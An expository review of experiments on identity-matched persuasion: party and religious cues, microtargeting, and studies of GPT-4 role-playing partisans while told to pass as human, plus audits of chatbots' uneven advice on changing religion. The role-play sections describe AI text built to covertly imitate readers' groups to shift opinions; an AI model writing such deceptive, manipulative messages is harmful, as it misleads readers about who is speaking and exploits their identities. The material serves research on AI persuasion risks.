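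Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested a version of this claim on more than 5,000 people who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden, using 24 policy issues and 48 messages. Before rating a policy, participants saw their party leader's position, a message arguing against that position, both, or neither. For example, some Trump voters learned that Trump supported waterboarding suspected terrorists. Some read a paragraph citing a Senate report in which the CIA concluded that such methods rarely produced reliable intelligence.

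The four conditions test whether people weigh an argument and their leader's position separately or dismiss the argument out of loyalty. Suppose average support for banning waterboarding is 50 among Trump voters who see neither text, 54 among those who read only the argument, and 42 among those who learn only Trump's position. Among those who see both, average support should be 46 if the argument still adds its 4 points, but should stay near 42 if they dismiss it.

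The results matched the first pattern. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand report that the messages changed attitudes by a similar amount whether or not people knew that their leader disagreed, across issues and demographic groups. The leader's position also affected attitudes, often more than the message did. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalyzed the study and confirmed its results.

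This is a problem for the strong form of Turner's account. A party leader is among the most prototypical members of the party, so an argument that contradicts the leader should have been less persuasive. Tappin suggests that the messages may have appealed to identities and values other than party. That could reconcile the result with the theory, but only if researchers can specify those identities in advance. The experiment also presented the leaders' positions without the justifications that partisan media normally supply, which might have weakened the arguments' effect more than the positions alone.

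The result means that a campaign can win over some of the other party's voters with a generic message, even when their leader opposes it. Any advantage from matching the message to those voters' group would have to add to that effect.

### Arguments built on the reader's values

Moral reframing means arguing for a policy by appealing to values that its opponents hold. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer showed in *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015) that people rarely do it unprompted. When asked to write an argument that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, fewer than one in ten liberals appealed to conservative values. Conservatives who wrote to liberals in favor of making English the official language were no more likely to appeal to liberal values.

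Feinberg and Willer then tested reframed arguments of their own. Conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that gay couples are proud and patriotic Americans than after reading about fairness and equality. Liberals supported higher military spending more after reading that the armed forces help poor recruits get ahead than after reading about national unity and strength. In 2018, Jan Voelkel and Feinberg applied the method to candidates and found that attacking Trump's loyalty to the country lowered his support among conservatives more than attacking his fairness did.

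An independent test of moral reframing by Day, Fiske and colleagues (2014) had less success. Moral frames strengthened the existing views of both conservatives and liberals, but they moved people toward the other side's view in only one of two studies, and only among conservatives. The evidence that reframing can change opponents' minds is therefore weaker than the evidence that it can strengthen supporters' views.

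Comparing an argument built on conservative values with one built on liberal values also cannot show whether matching readers' values makes an argument more persuasive or mismatching them makes it less so. The comparison cannot show whether readers respond to the values themselves or to what those values suggest about the writer's group. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role‑playing large language models and human experts*, expected partisan role-play to work through both similarity and moral reframing, but did not try to separate them.

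*Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* describes an experiment that varied the messenger's party and the framing of the message independently. The topic was solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight away from it. As the title indicates, party mattered more than framing. The researchers compared a messenger from the reader's own party with one from the other party, on scales from 0 to 10:

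| Readers | Gain in trust in the messenger | Gain in support for the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 1.03 | 0.37 |
| Democrats | 1.26 | 0.41 |

Support rose by only about a third as much as trust, so each extra point of trust raised support by at most about a third of a point, and by less if something else also contributed. The result suggests that an AI message could make its writer seem much more trustworthy and still change few opinions about the policy. Solar geoengineering is as unfamiliar to most people as Cohen's welfare plans were, yet the gap in support was only about 4 points on a 0 to 100 scale.

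### Campaign advertisements

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested the long-standing theory that political advertisements' small average effects hide large effects on certain audiences. During the 2016 presidential election, they ran 59 experiments on 49 real advertisements with 34,000 Americans. In each of 29 weeks, they randomly assigned people to watch either campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement. Participants then rated the candidates on a five-point scale and said how they planned to vote.

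An advertisement moved ratings of its target by an average of 0.05 points in the intended direction, or about 1.2 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The effect on voting was 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and ads from outside groups about as well as ads from the candidates. Independents were no easier to persuade than partisans.

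The evidence on matching was mixed. Among Democrats, advertisements favoring their own side had an effect of 0.106 points, while those favoring Republicans had an effect of −0.026. This gap equals 3.3 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Among Republicans, both kinds had small positive effects of about 0.04 points, neither statistically significant. A general tendency to respond more to one's own side should have appeared in both parties. The advertisements also differed in more than the party they favored, since 30 attacked Trump and only 3 promoted him.

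Coppock and colleagues also point out that if journals had published only the statistically significant results, readers would have seen four experiments, including one with an effect of nearly −0.5 points and another with an effect above +0.5, each about ten times the size of the true average. Researchers might have invented theories to explain why some ads worked so well and others backfired. Selective publication could also help explain why the early laboratory studies report such large effects, because an experiment with 12 people per condition can reach significance only if its estimate is very large.

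Voters are hard to persuade about presidential candidates because they already have firm opinions of them. The experiments also measured the effect of only one extra advertisement in a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands, and they did not test for differences by personality or moral values. But other kinds of campaign provide similar evidence. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analyzed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran on 617 advertisements, with more than 500,000 respondents. The archive of experiments was complete, so selective publication could not distort the results. Some advertisements worked somewhat better than others, but common theories of persuasion were poor at predicting which.

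In the experiments on COVID-19 messages in *Endorsements vs. information*, partisan endorsers often lowered people's intentions to get vaccinated, and Trump's endorsement raised intentions in some groups and lowered them in others. Nonpartisan information and expert guidance often helped and rarely polarized people.

### Microtargeting and the 70 percent advantage

If theories cannot predict which message will work on whom, a campaign can test its messages first. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues studied this approach in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). They tested a set of policy advertisements on one sample and used machine learning to predict which would work best on which people. They then compared this kind of microtargeting with two simpler strategies in a new sample: showing everyone the advertisement that had done best overall, and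 choosing advertisements without testing.

MIT News reported that targeting was 70 percent more effective than the best single advertisement. The practical importance of this advantage depends on how well the single advertisement works. If the single advertisement raises support for a policy by 3 points, targeting raises it by 5.1, which is 2.1 points more. If the single advertisement raises support by 1 point, the advantage is 0.7 points.

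The 70 percent figure also comes from a favorable case, in which every advertisement argued for the same policy. Even then, the advantage appeared mainly on one of the study's two policies. In a second experiment, the researchers used targeting to choose which issue to raise with each person. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes their conclusion that this did no better than showing everyone a single pretested advertisement on the same issue. Targeting still beat choosing advertisements without testing, so a large part of the benefit came from finding a good advertisement.

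According to MIT Sloan, targeting people by a single attribute, such as party, worked as well as combining several, such as ideology, age and moral values. A campaign that knows only which party a voter supports may therefore already be able to get most of the benefit of targeting.

The algorithm chose whichever existing advertisement had performed best with people similar to the voter, whether or not it sounded like the voter's own group. That advertisement may have performed best because its argument appealed to those people. The study is good evidence that different arguments suit different groups, but it doesn't show that using a group's voice or a shared "we" makes an advertisement more persuasive.

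### The matching advantage to expect from AI text

On a common scale from 0 to 100, the gaps between messages from a person's own side and from the other side are as follows:

| Experiment | Comparison | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen | Own or other party backs an invented welfare plan | 39 to 47 |
| Wyer | Own or other party argues about euthanasia | 29 to 43 |
| *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* | Messenger from own or other party | About 4 |
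| Coppock and colleagues, Democrats | Ads favoring own or other side | 3.3 |
| Coppock and colleagues, Republicans | Ads favoring own or other side | Close to 0 |

The larger and more realistic experiments are the better guide, and they suggest a gap of 0 to 4 points between matched and mismatched messages. If the bonus for matching and the penalty for mismatching each make up about half of that gap, as in Cohen's second experiment, a matched message should beat a generic one by 0 to 2 points. The microtargeting study supports a similar range if the best generic message moves opinion by no more than about 3 points.

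AI text without a named source should fall toward the lower end of the range, because participants in most of these experiments knew which party was speaking, while a reader of unattributed text has to infer the writer's party from voice and values and may not notice it. An advantage well above 2 points is most plausible when a policy is new, people know little about it, and they look to their party for guidance.

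Under the same assumptions as the earlier sample-size calculation, an experiment needs about 2,450 readers per condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point advantage, and about 9,800 for a 1-point advantage.

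## Experiments on appeals to religious identity

One might expect religion to produce a larger matching advantage than party does, because many believers see their faith as central to who they are and already look to scripture and clergy for moral guidance. Researchers who run experiments on religion and politics have generally claimed that religious messages persuade because they are religious, that they work better on people who belong to a religion, and that they work best on the devout.

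Sarkar and Coppock (2026), in *The Effects of Religious Messages and Endorsements on Political Attitudes*, tested all three claims. They obtained the original data from 43 studies and reanalyzed them with the same statistical models. The effects below are in percentage points:

| Comparison | Average effect | Standard deviation across studies |
|---|---|---|
| Religious message or no relevant message | 1 | 4 |
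| Religious message or a similar secular one | 1 | 2 |
| Religious leader's endorsement of a policy | 1 | 3 |

Each average has a standard error of 1 point, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from −1 to 3. The comparison with a secular message (for example, a biblical appeal for charity compared with an appeal to common humanity) comes closest to measuring the advantage of matching. Its average falls in the middle of the 0 to 2 points that the experiments on parties suggested.

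Individual estimates for a religious message compared with no relevant message varied widely around the averages, from −14 to +31 points, so someone who read only a few of these studies could reach very different conclusions about religious appeals depending on which ones they chose.

The effects were also about 1 point both for people with a religious affiliation and for people without one, and they did not differ by how religious people were. This fits poorly with social identity theory, which predicts larger effects among members and strong identifiers. The averages are too imprecise to rule out a difference of about a point, but a large difference should have shown up if religious messages worked mainly by activating a shared identity.

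### A medical expert who is also a Christian

The cleanest test kept the speaker and his advice the same and varied only the religious information people received. In *Religious identity cues increase vaccination intentions and trust in medical experts*, Chu, Pink and Willer (2021) recruited 1,765 American Christians who were unvaccinated against COVID-19 and at least moderately religious. All read a biography of Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, watched him answer questions about the vaccines, and read an essay about doctors' support for vaccination. For half, the biography also identified Collins as a Christian, the video opened with him declaring his trust in Jesus, and the essay added statistics on how many medical experts are religious.

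The group that saw only the medical material got what amounts to a generic message, so the differences measure a matching advantage. On 100-point scales, they were:

| Outcome | Matching advantage |
|---|---|
| Belief that Collins shares the participant's values | 14.2 |
| Trust in Collins | 8.42 |
| Willingness to encourage others to get vaccinated | 1.69 |
| Intention to get vaccinated | 1.45 |

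Trust rose almost six times as much as the intention to get vaccinated in one experiment, and about three times as much as support for solar geoengineering in the other. Both experiments support the prediction about trust far more strongly than the one about persuasion.

The earlier calculation called for 4,400 people per condition to detect a gain of about 1.45 points. Chu and colleagues could detect it with roughly 880 because they also asked about vaccination intentions beforehand, which let them remove much of the variation between people. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 2.73, so the true advantage could be close to zero.

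In their analysis of why the cue worked, the belief in shared values raised vaccination intentions by 3.37 points, more than twice the whole effect, so everything else about the religious material must have lowered them by 1.92 points. Collins's declaration of faith may have put some people off while winning others over. Or the analysis may overstate the role of the belief in shared values, which the researchers did not assign at random.

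The cue worked better on more religious participants, as the theory predicts, although the evidence for this difference was borderline for vaccination intentions (p = 0.05). Sarkar and Coppock's wider set of experiments showed no such pattern, so the pattern may depend on the topic. Devout Christians who assume that scientists don't share their values would learn more from Collins's biography than from a pastor's.

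Dennis, Moravec and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of the Effectiveness of Identity-Based Public Health Announcements*, reported a much larger effect, even though they tested a smaller change. Their 292 American participants each read two short notices, one about wearing masks and one about staying at home. One notice came from the US Public Health Service. For participants who identified mainly as Christians, the other supposedly came from the chaplain of the US Senate and described the advice as part of "a Christian duty to love our neighbors". The study's main result was that the Christian notice raised these participants' willingness to comply by 12.74 points out of 100.

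That 12.74-point figure is probably the gap between matched and mismatched readers. The same regression includes a separate effect of −6.86 points for reading the Christian notice. If the two add up, as they normally do in such a model, matched readers gained 12.74 − 6.86 = 5.88 points over the generic notice. Even this may be too high. Only 55 people counted as matched, and they had to identify strongly as Christians and not distrust the chaplain. A real campaign would also reach Christians who distrust the chaplain.

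### Climate change as a religious duty

Collins's advice was the same in both conditions, but other experiments put religion into the argument itself. In *A Social Identity Approach to Engaging Christians*, Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues (2019) first surveyed 2,544 people across two national surveys, in which Christians named "protecting God's creation" as a top reason for wanting to reduce global warming. They then ran an exploratory experiment and a preregistered replication, with 1,620 participants in total. A message about stewardship, the idea that God has entrusted the earth to human care, significantly increased Christians' belief in climate change and their pro-environmental views.

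Participants came to see environmental protection as a moral and religious issue and to think that other Christians care about it, and these two changes statistically explained the increase. The change in their beliefs about other Christians fits Turner's account, while the change in how they saw the issue fits the rival explanation based on the reader's existing values. Freiling, Cacciatore and McKasy (2025), in *Religious values and confidence in science*, describe the message as combining the stewardship argument with a reminder of the reader's Christian identity, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. They call the early evidence on religious appeals about the environment mixed.

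One way to separate them is to tell people only what their group believes. Boston College describes a survey in which American Christians guessed that about half of their religious leaders doubted that humans cause climate change, when only about 10 percent did. In a follow-up with nearly 1,000 Christians, researchers told about half of them the true figure, which reduced the misperception. A campaign could use a fact like this without imitating anyone's voice.

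A message matched to Christian readers can support or oppose climate policy, because the Bible contains material for both positions. *Green as the gospel*, a set of three studies with 1,389 participants, compared passages about stewardship with messages about dominion, the belief that God gave humans dominance over nature. Religious participants who read the stewardship passages were more concerned about climate change than those who read the dominion messages or a control passage.

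### Greetings in India and a cleric's robes in Afghanistan

Armand, Augsburg and colleagues (2024), in *Religious proximity and misinformation*, tested a minimal religious cue in a field experiment. Between October 2020 and January 2021, they sent recorded phone messages to slum residents in Lucknow and Kanpur, two Indian cities with a history of tension between Hindus and Muslims. A local citizen introduced each message with either a Hindu or a Muslim greeting, chosen at random. The rest of the message was either advice from hospital doctors about avoiding COVID-19 or, for the control group, Bollywood gossip. The recording did not reveal the doctors' religion.

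People listened to 13.3 percent more of the doctors' message when the greeting matched their religion. The advice improved reported compliance with measures such as masks and hand-washing mainly when the greeting matched. A matched greeting had no effect when gossip followed it. This suggests that the shared identity helped by getting people to pay attention to useful content, much as students in Mackie's experiments read arguments from their own university more closely.

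Listeners who heard the doctors' advice after a matched greeting also agreed 4.6 percent less with misinformation from citizens of their own religion than those who heard it after a mismatched greeting. A messenger from people's own group can apparently make them less willing to accept that group's false claims.

The experiment had no neutral greeting, so it cannot show whether the ingroup greeting helped, the outgroup greeting hurt, or both. The setting probably also favored a large effect, because false claims that Muslims were spreading the virus were circulating at the time and would have made religion highly salient. Still, this experiment is the closest of these to what an LLM can do easily, since an automated campaign could tailor the greeting in each of a million messages.

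*Clerics and Scriptures* (2017) tested the effect of religious authority on donations in Afghanistan. A Muslim cleric, dressed sometimes in civilian clothes and sometimes as a cleric, asked day laborers to donate to a hospital. Half of the laborers gave when he wore civilian clothes, compared with 83 percent when he dressed as a cleric. But the average donation did not rise, because most of the men who gave when he was dressed as a cleric gave the smallest amount possible.

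Nearly everyone in Afghanistan is Muslim, so the laborers would have assumed the man asking for donations was a fellow Muslim, whichever outfit he wore. The robes added authority, which was enough to get a token donation when he asked face to face. This looks more like compliance than persuasion. A text message from an AI "imam" would have neither the robes nor the face-to-face pressure.

### Candidates, and the cost of reaching the wrong reader

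An appeal that pleases one religious group may annoy everyone else. *When Pandering is Not Persuasive* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2011) measured both reactions in a survey experiment with 2,500 Americans. Participants read about a fictional candidate for Congress named Williams, randomly described as a Democrat or a Republican, who vowed to "work hard on behalf of" the middle class, religious conservatives, Latinos or unions. They then rated how likely they would be to vote for him, from 0 to 100.

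Most of the targeted appeals didn't raise support among the people they were meant for. The exception was the Republican's promise to religious conservatives. Compared with the promise to the middle class, it raised support by about 23 points among born-again Christians and lowered it by about 30 among everyone else. When the Democrat made the same promise, he did no better among born-again Christians than with the middle-class promise, perhaps because they didn't believe him. His average support across all participants was 23.4, compared with 40.5 for the Republican.

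In *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity*, Hersh and Schaffner (2013) extended the work to several experiments and reached a similar conclusion. Voters rarely preferred a targeted appeal to a general one, and people who received an appeal meant for another group penalized the candidate enough to cancel the gains from targeting.

Whether a matched appeal pays therefore depends on how accurately a campaign can pick its recipients. Let *p* be the share of recipients who belong to the group, *g* the points gained among members, and *l* the points lost among everyone else, both compared with a generic message. Then

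average gain = *p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*

and the appeal breaks even when

*p* = *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*)

If an appeal gains 2 points among members and loses 4 among others, it has a positive average effect only when more than two thirds of recipients (4 ÷ 6) are members. With a list that is 80 percent accurate, the campaign gains an average of 0.8 points per recipient (1.6 − 0.8). With one that is 60 percent accurate, it loses 0.4.

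For the Republican Williams, the break-even point is 30 ÷ 53, or about 57 percent. Born-again Christians made up 32 percent of the sample, so making the promise to everyone would have lost him about 13 points on average.

Real campaign lists contain many errors. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Barack and Mitt, take note*, Hersh estimated that a quarter of the people whom campaigns target as Latino do not identify that way. A database that campaigns use listed Hersh himself as an unmarried Protestant, although he is married and Jewish. Non-Latinos who saw the Latino appeal rated Williams about 25 points lower than those who saw the generic one. With a quarter of recipients misclassified, the appeal would have to gain more than 8 points among Latinos to break even, but Latinos rated Williams about the same after either message.

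These penalties are far larger than any effect in Sarkar and Coppock's averages, in which religious messages did no harm among people without a religious affiliation. The difference is probably due to Williams's vow to work for religious conservatives, from which other voters could infer that he would put someone else's interests first. They knew almost nothing else about him. The general appeal was also hard to beat because as many as 86 percent of Americans place themselves somewhere in the middle class, so it was a matched message for most participants too. A religious argument for a policy that would benefit everyone should carry much less risk than a promise to one group.

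### What LLMs tell people who are thinking of changing religion

People wrote the messages in all of these experiments, so none of them isolates whether matching AI text to readers' religion makes it more persuasive. An LLM could write the greeting or the stewardship argument, but it could not honestly declare its faith as Collins did.

The evidence is better on what LLMs write about religion when nobody asks them to take a side. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from eight families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In each prompt, the user had belonged to one religion all their life, now felt drawn to another, and wanted the model's thoughts. The prompts covered every ordered pair among 14 categories, including atheism and agnosticism, which made 182 conversions per model and 3,640 responses in all.

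Another LLM, GPT 5.4, scored each response from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Six people checked a sample of 28 responses, and GPT 5.4's score was within a point of their consensus 88 percent of the time. The researchers then compared each model's support for joining a religion with its support for leaving it. A model that averaged 5 for joining a religion and 3 for leaving it would have an asymmetry of 2 points in that religion's favor.

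Every model treated some religions more favorably than others. On average, they favored Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and disfavored atheism, agnosticism and Jehovah's Witnesses. The models had 58 percent higher odds of encouraging someone to leave Jehovah's Witnesses than to leave Catholicism, and 67 percent lower odds of encouraging someone to join.

The models often disagreed. On average they treated Buddhism roughly neutrally, but only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favored it while Grok 4.20, GPT 5.4 and others strongly disfavored it. Anthropic's models tended to discourage any change of religion, and the rest tended to encourage whatever the user proposed. Grok 4.20 had the largest asymmetries. A person's choice of chatbot can therefore affect whether it encourages or warns them.

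Israelsen and colleagues do not call all of this bias. Some religions demand more of their members or are less open to converts, and a fair adviser might mention that. They also did not measure how people respond to the advice, so the audit shows unequal treatment but not whether it changes anyone's beliefs.

If an LLM writes more warmly about Catholics than about Jehovah's Witnesses, an experiment on AI-written appeals might find a matching advantage for one group and not the other only because one text was better. The audit tested advice, and models may behave differently when asked to write in a believer's voice, so researchers would need members of each religion to rate the texts before the experiment.

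One of the audit's researchers also searched the 28 sample responses for the persuasion techniques that the psychologist Robert Cialdini has described. Appeals to consistency or commitment, such as presenting a new faith as a continuation of the old one, appeared in 23 responses, and appeals to authority appeared in 17. "Unity", Cialdini's term for an appeal to shared identity, appeared in none. The models did not present themselves as fellow believers when they gave advice about religion, so a campaign that wanted them to appeal to a shared identity would probably have to ask for it.

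## AI messages written in the voice of the reader's party

Hackenburg and colleagues studied partisan role-play, which means instructing a language model to write as a supporter of a given party, such as a Democrat or a Republican. Their experiment is the most direct test so far of whether AI text persuades better in the voice of the reader's own party, and they found little or no advantage. It is less clear how much this counts against social identity theory, because more than half the time readers failed to name the party the model was imitating.

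### The role-play experiment

In late 2023, 2,454 Democrats and 2,501 Republicans took part in the experiment. The researchers picked three polarized statements: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that American elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. A control group read nothing. Everyone else read three messages, one on each issue, that argued either for all three statements or against all three. Readers then answered four questions about each issue on scales from 0 to 100.

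Professional political consultants wrote some of the messages, and GPT-4 wrote the rest as a Democrat, as a Republican, or with no party role. In the role-play conditions, the researchers told GPT-4 to adopt "the language and beliefs" of a partisan American Democrat or Republican and to choose arguments that such a person would find persuasive, even when that party usually takes the opposite position. It was not allowed to reveal its assigned party or mention liberals or conservatives. In all three GPT-4 conditions, the model was also told to pass as a human.

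The experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues tested the group's voice and values together, without a named source or a shared "we". It had a control group, a generic message, and matched and mismatched messages that readers from both parties saw. The researchers asked participants which party they belonged to, but not how strongly they identified with it or whether they trusted the writer. The experiment can therefore test the prediction about attitude change, but not the predictions about trust or about people who identify strongly with their party.

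### Matched, mismatched and generic messages

Each published number is support for the statement after a matched message minus support after a mismatched one. Messages against a statement are meant to lower support, so for them a negative number favors matching. For example, if a matched message against deportations lowers support from 50 to 45 and a mismatched one lowers it from 50 to 46, the matched message has persuaded people more, and the difference is 45 − 46 = −1.

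When the messages argued for the statements, matched role-play beat mismatched role-play by 1.71 points (p = 0.112). When they argued against the statements, the difference was −0.58 (p = 0.600), which also favors matching. Neither difference is statistically significant.

The comparison with generic messages measures the matching advantage. Matched messages beat generic ones by 1.23 points when arguing for the statements (p = 0.258), but generic messages did better by 1.28 points when arguing against them (p = 0.244). The average matching advantage is therefore almost exactly zero. The p-values imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −1.5 to 1.5 points. This is consistent with the range of 0 to 2 points that experiments with human-written messages suggested, but it makes the upper end unlikely for role-play of this kind.

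In the table below, signs are reversed where necessary so that a positive number means the matched message was more persuasive. An asterisk marks results that remain significant under a stricter threshold, which the researchers used because they ran six tests for each comparison.

| The message argued that | Matched vs. mismatched | Matched vs. generic | Matched vs. consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
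| Elections are rigged | 4.26* | 2.55 | 6.69* |
| Deportations are a good solution | 1.21 | 1.48 | 4.88* |
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response | 3.69* | −0.33 | 5.94* |
| Elections are not rigged | −0.55 | −2.44 | −1.58 |
| Deportations are not a good solution | −1.41 | −1.06 | −1.13 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | −0.34 | −0.34 | 1.15 |

The two exceptions to the overall result are the claim that elections are rigged and the case against vaccine mandates, where matched messages clearly beat mismatched ones. On rigged elections, the matched message beat the generic one by 2.55 points, and the mismatched message did about 1.7 points worse than the generic one. On vaccine mandates, the matched message did no better than the generic one, while the mismatched message did about 4 points worse.

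Matched messages did better than mismatched ones on all three positions associated with the American right, and slightly worse on all three associated with the left. Social identity theory does not explain this difference. One possible reason is that GPT-4 found new arguments when it had to persuade Democrats of a right-wing position. For example, a Democrat who doubts stories about illegal ballots may still worry about gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favor one party. In a separate analysis of Democratic readers, Hackenburg and colleagues found that messages written in the role of a Democrat beat the generic message by 3.71 points on rigged elections. That advantage could come from better-chosen arguments, as in moral reframing, rather than from the writer's apparent party.

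### The comparison with political consultants

Eight consultants wrote the human messages from the same request that GPT-4 received when it had no party role. Matched role-play messages outperformed theirs by 4.24 points when arguing for the statements (p < 0.001) and by a non-significant 1.08 points when arguing against. Even without a party role, GPT-4's generic messages outperformed the consultants' by 3.01 and 2.35 points, respectively, and both differences were significant.

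GPT-4's lead over the consultants came almost entirely from right-wing positions. It roughly equaled them on left-wing positions, where they had the advantage of believing what they wrote. All the consultants were Democrats, and they may have been bad at arguing for things they didn't believe. Their right-wing messages were about as long as their left-wing ones, so there is no obvious sign that they put in less effort. They also wrote alone and in an unfamiliar format, whereas a real campaign might spend weeks on a message.

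### Whether readers noticed the voice

After each message, participants guessed the writer's party. This works as a manipulation check, and Hackenburg and colleagues report the results in their supplement:

| Writer | Readers who guessed a Democrat | Readers who guessed a Republican |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as a Democrat | 51.1% | – |
| GPT-4 as a Republican | – | 41.6% |
| GPT-4 with no party role | 44.8% | 35.4% |

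Readers correctly identified the party the AI was role-playing 46 percent of the time. Even that figure overstates the effect of the role-play, because many readers would have named the intended party anyway. Almost 45 percent thought the generic messages came from a Democrat, perhaps because people associate support for vaccine mandates with Democrats. Telling the AI to write as a Democrat raised that share by 6.3 percentage points, and telling it to write as a Republican raised the share who thought the writer was a Republican by 6.2 points.

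If role-play works by making the writer seem like a member of the reader's group, its effect should be

matching advantage = value of being seen as ingroup × increase in the share of readers who see the writer that way

Suppose a reader who thinks the writer is a fellow partisan moves 10 points further than one who doesn't, which would be a very large effect by the standards of recent experiments. If role-play changed the perception of 6 percent of readers, its average advantage would be only 10 × 0.06 = 0.6 points. Detecting that would take about 27,000 readers per condition under the assumptions of the earlier sample-size calculation. Hackenburg and colleagues had about 550, each of whom judged three issues.

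The data are compatible with an advantage of up to about 1.5 points, and 1.5 ÷ 0.06 = 25. Being seen as a fellow partisan could therefore have an effect of anywhere from 0 to 25 points, and the results would look much the same. This makes the experiment a weak test of whether people listen more to their own side, though it is a good test of what GPT-4 could do with these instructions.

The formula omits several reasons why role-play might work even though readers can't identify the writer's party. Role-play can also change the arguments, which may persuade readers who never think about the party. The percentages pool readers from both parties, and a Republican may be better than a Democrat at recognizing a Republican voice. Some readers may also respond to a familiar tone without being able to name its source. Because these are all reasons to expect an advantage, they don't explain why the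 measured one was close to zero.

Suspicion of AI doesn't explain the result either. Participants thought an AI had written the messages 18.8 percent of the time for the Democratic role-play, 25.3 percent for the Republican role-play, 27.1 percent for generic GPT-4 text, and 25 percent for the consultants' messages. Readers evidently could not tell human and AI writing apart, and role-play did not make them more likely to suspect AI than generic text did.

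Hackenburg and colleagues point out that real influence operations may openly name the party they claim to support. They banned party cues from their own experiment, which kept it focused on voice and values but also removed the easiest way to tell readers which side the writer was on.

### Whether a model can speak for a group

The researchers suggest two reasons why GPT-4 imitated partisans poorly. The model may have represented partisans' beliefs inaccurately, or its training on human ratings may have led it to reduce each party to a single typical opinion, which would make its messages sound like stereotypes.

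Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, found both problems for other kinds of groups. They asked four models, including GPT-4, to speak as members of 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. They compared the answers with those of 3,200 people, some writing about their own group and others imitating a group they did not belong to.

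For several groups, the models' answers sounded more like outsiders imitating the group than like its members. For the question of what life is like for a white person in America, this was true in 23 of 24 comparisons across models and measures. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. The models' answers also varied less than people's. GPT-4's 100 answers to a question tended to cover only about three of five possible positions.

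Wang and colleagues trace both problems to how models learn. People writing online rarely say who they are, so when a group's name appears, the writer may well be an outsider talking about the group. Training also rewards the most likely next words, which favors typical answers over unusual ones. None of the groups in the study was a political party, and partisans often name their party in what they write, so models may have more firsthand text from partisans to learn from. The study's models and the version of GPT-4 in the role-play experiment all date from 2023.

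Studies suggest that language models can exaggerate the differences between parties. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) compared models' estimates of where the parties stand on issues with human answers, and found that the models tended to place the parties too far apart. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) had GPT-4o mini act out personas, which are descriptions of people. With full political personas, the model's ratings of parties and candidates were more polarized than those in real surveys. Removing some of the political statements reduced the extreme partisanship but made the gap between the parties smaller than the real one. No version matched all three of the study's benchmarks.

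Models exaggerate partisanship in surveys, but readers could barely detect it in GPT-4's messages. The difference between the tasks may explain this. A model that answers a survey can show its party by choosing an extreme position. In the role-play experiment, the researchers chose the position and banned party labels, so GPT-4 could show its party only through its style and selection of arguments.

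### Hostility that comes with the role

Assigning a model a party also changes how it responds to the other party's values. In *Persona Setting Pitfall*, Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rate six Republican and six Democratic value statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), 100 times each. They repeated the test after telling the model it was a Republican who believed in fewer government services, or a Democrat who believed in more.

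| Identity given to GPT-4o | Agreement with Republican statements | Agreement with Democratic statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.53 | 2.43 |
| Republican | 0.90 | −0.54 |
| Democrat | −2.54 | 2.84 |

Prompted as a Republican, GPT-4o agreed with Republican statements 2.43 points more and with Democratic statements 2.97 points less. Prompted as a Democrat, it agreed with Democratic statements 0.41 points more and with Republican statements 1.02 points less. Dong and colleagues conclude that bias against the outgroup is at least as strong as favoritism toward the ingroup. The Democratic figures are weak support for this, because GPT-4o already agreed with Democratic statements so strongly that its agreement could rise by at most 0.57. The changes were much smaller when the prompt gave only a party label or only a description of the party's beliefs.

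GPT-4o expressed its assigned party's views far more strongly when playing a Democrat than when playing a Republican. Its lukewarm agreement as a Republican is not necessarily a mistake, because actual Republicans might also reject some of the statements, such as the one that nobody can feel naturally homosexual. But if GPT-4 had a similar imbalance, that could explain why readers recognized its Democratic voice more often than its Republican one.

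The tendency also appears without any party label. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) asked 56 models to complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models with only basic training on text associated the ingroup with positive things and the outgroup with negative ones. Some models with further training to follow instructions did too, although that training can reduce the bias.

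A campaign that asks a model for warmth toward Republicans may also get hostility toward Democrats. An experiment that compares a message containing both with a neutral one would test an attack on the outgroup along with an appeal to the ingroup. Researchers could check for this by having people rate the hostility of each text beforehand.

Better imitation may also require a different kind of model. Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* that chat training gives a model one helpful voice and removes many others. They used base models, which have not had that training, and gave each simulated person a long life story in the form of an interview. They tested the models with a game in which a player divides money with a stranger from either party. In one study of real people, Democrats gave members of their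 own party $0.66 more than they gave Republicans, and Republicans favored their own party by $0.65. The Mixtral model produced similar gaps of $0.70 and $0.60 with life stories, but only $0.26 and $0.22 with a short list of demographic facts.

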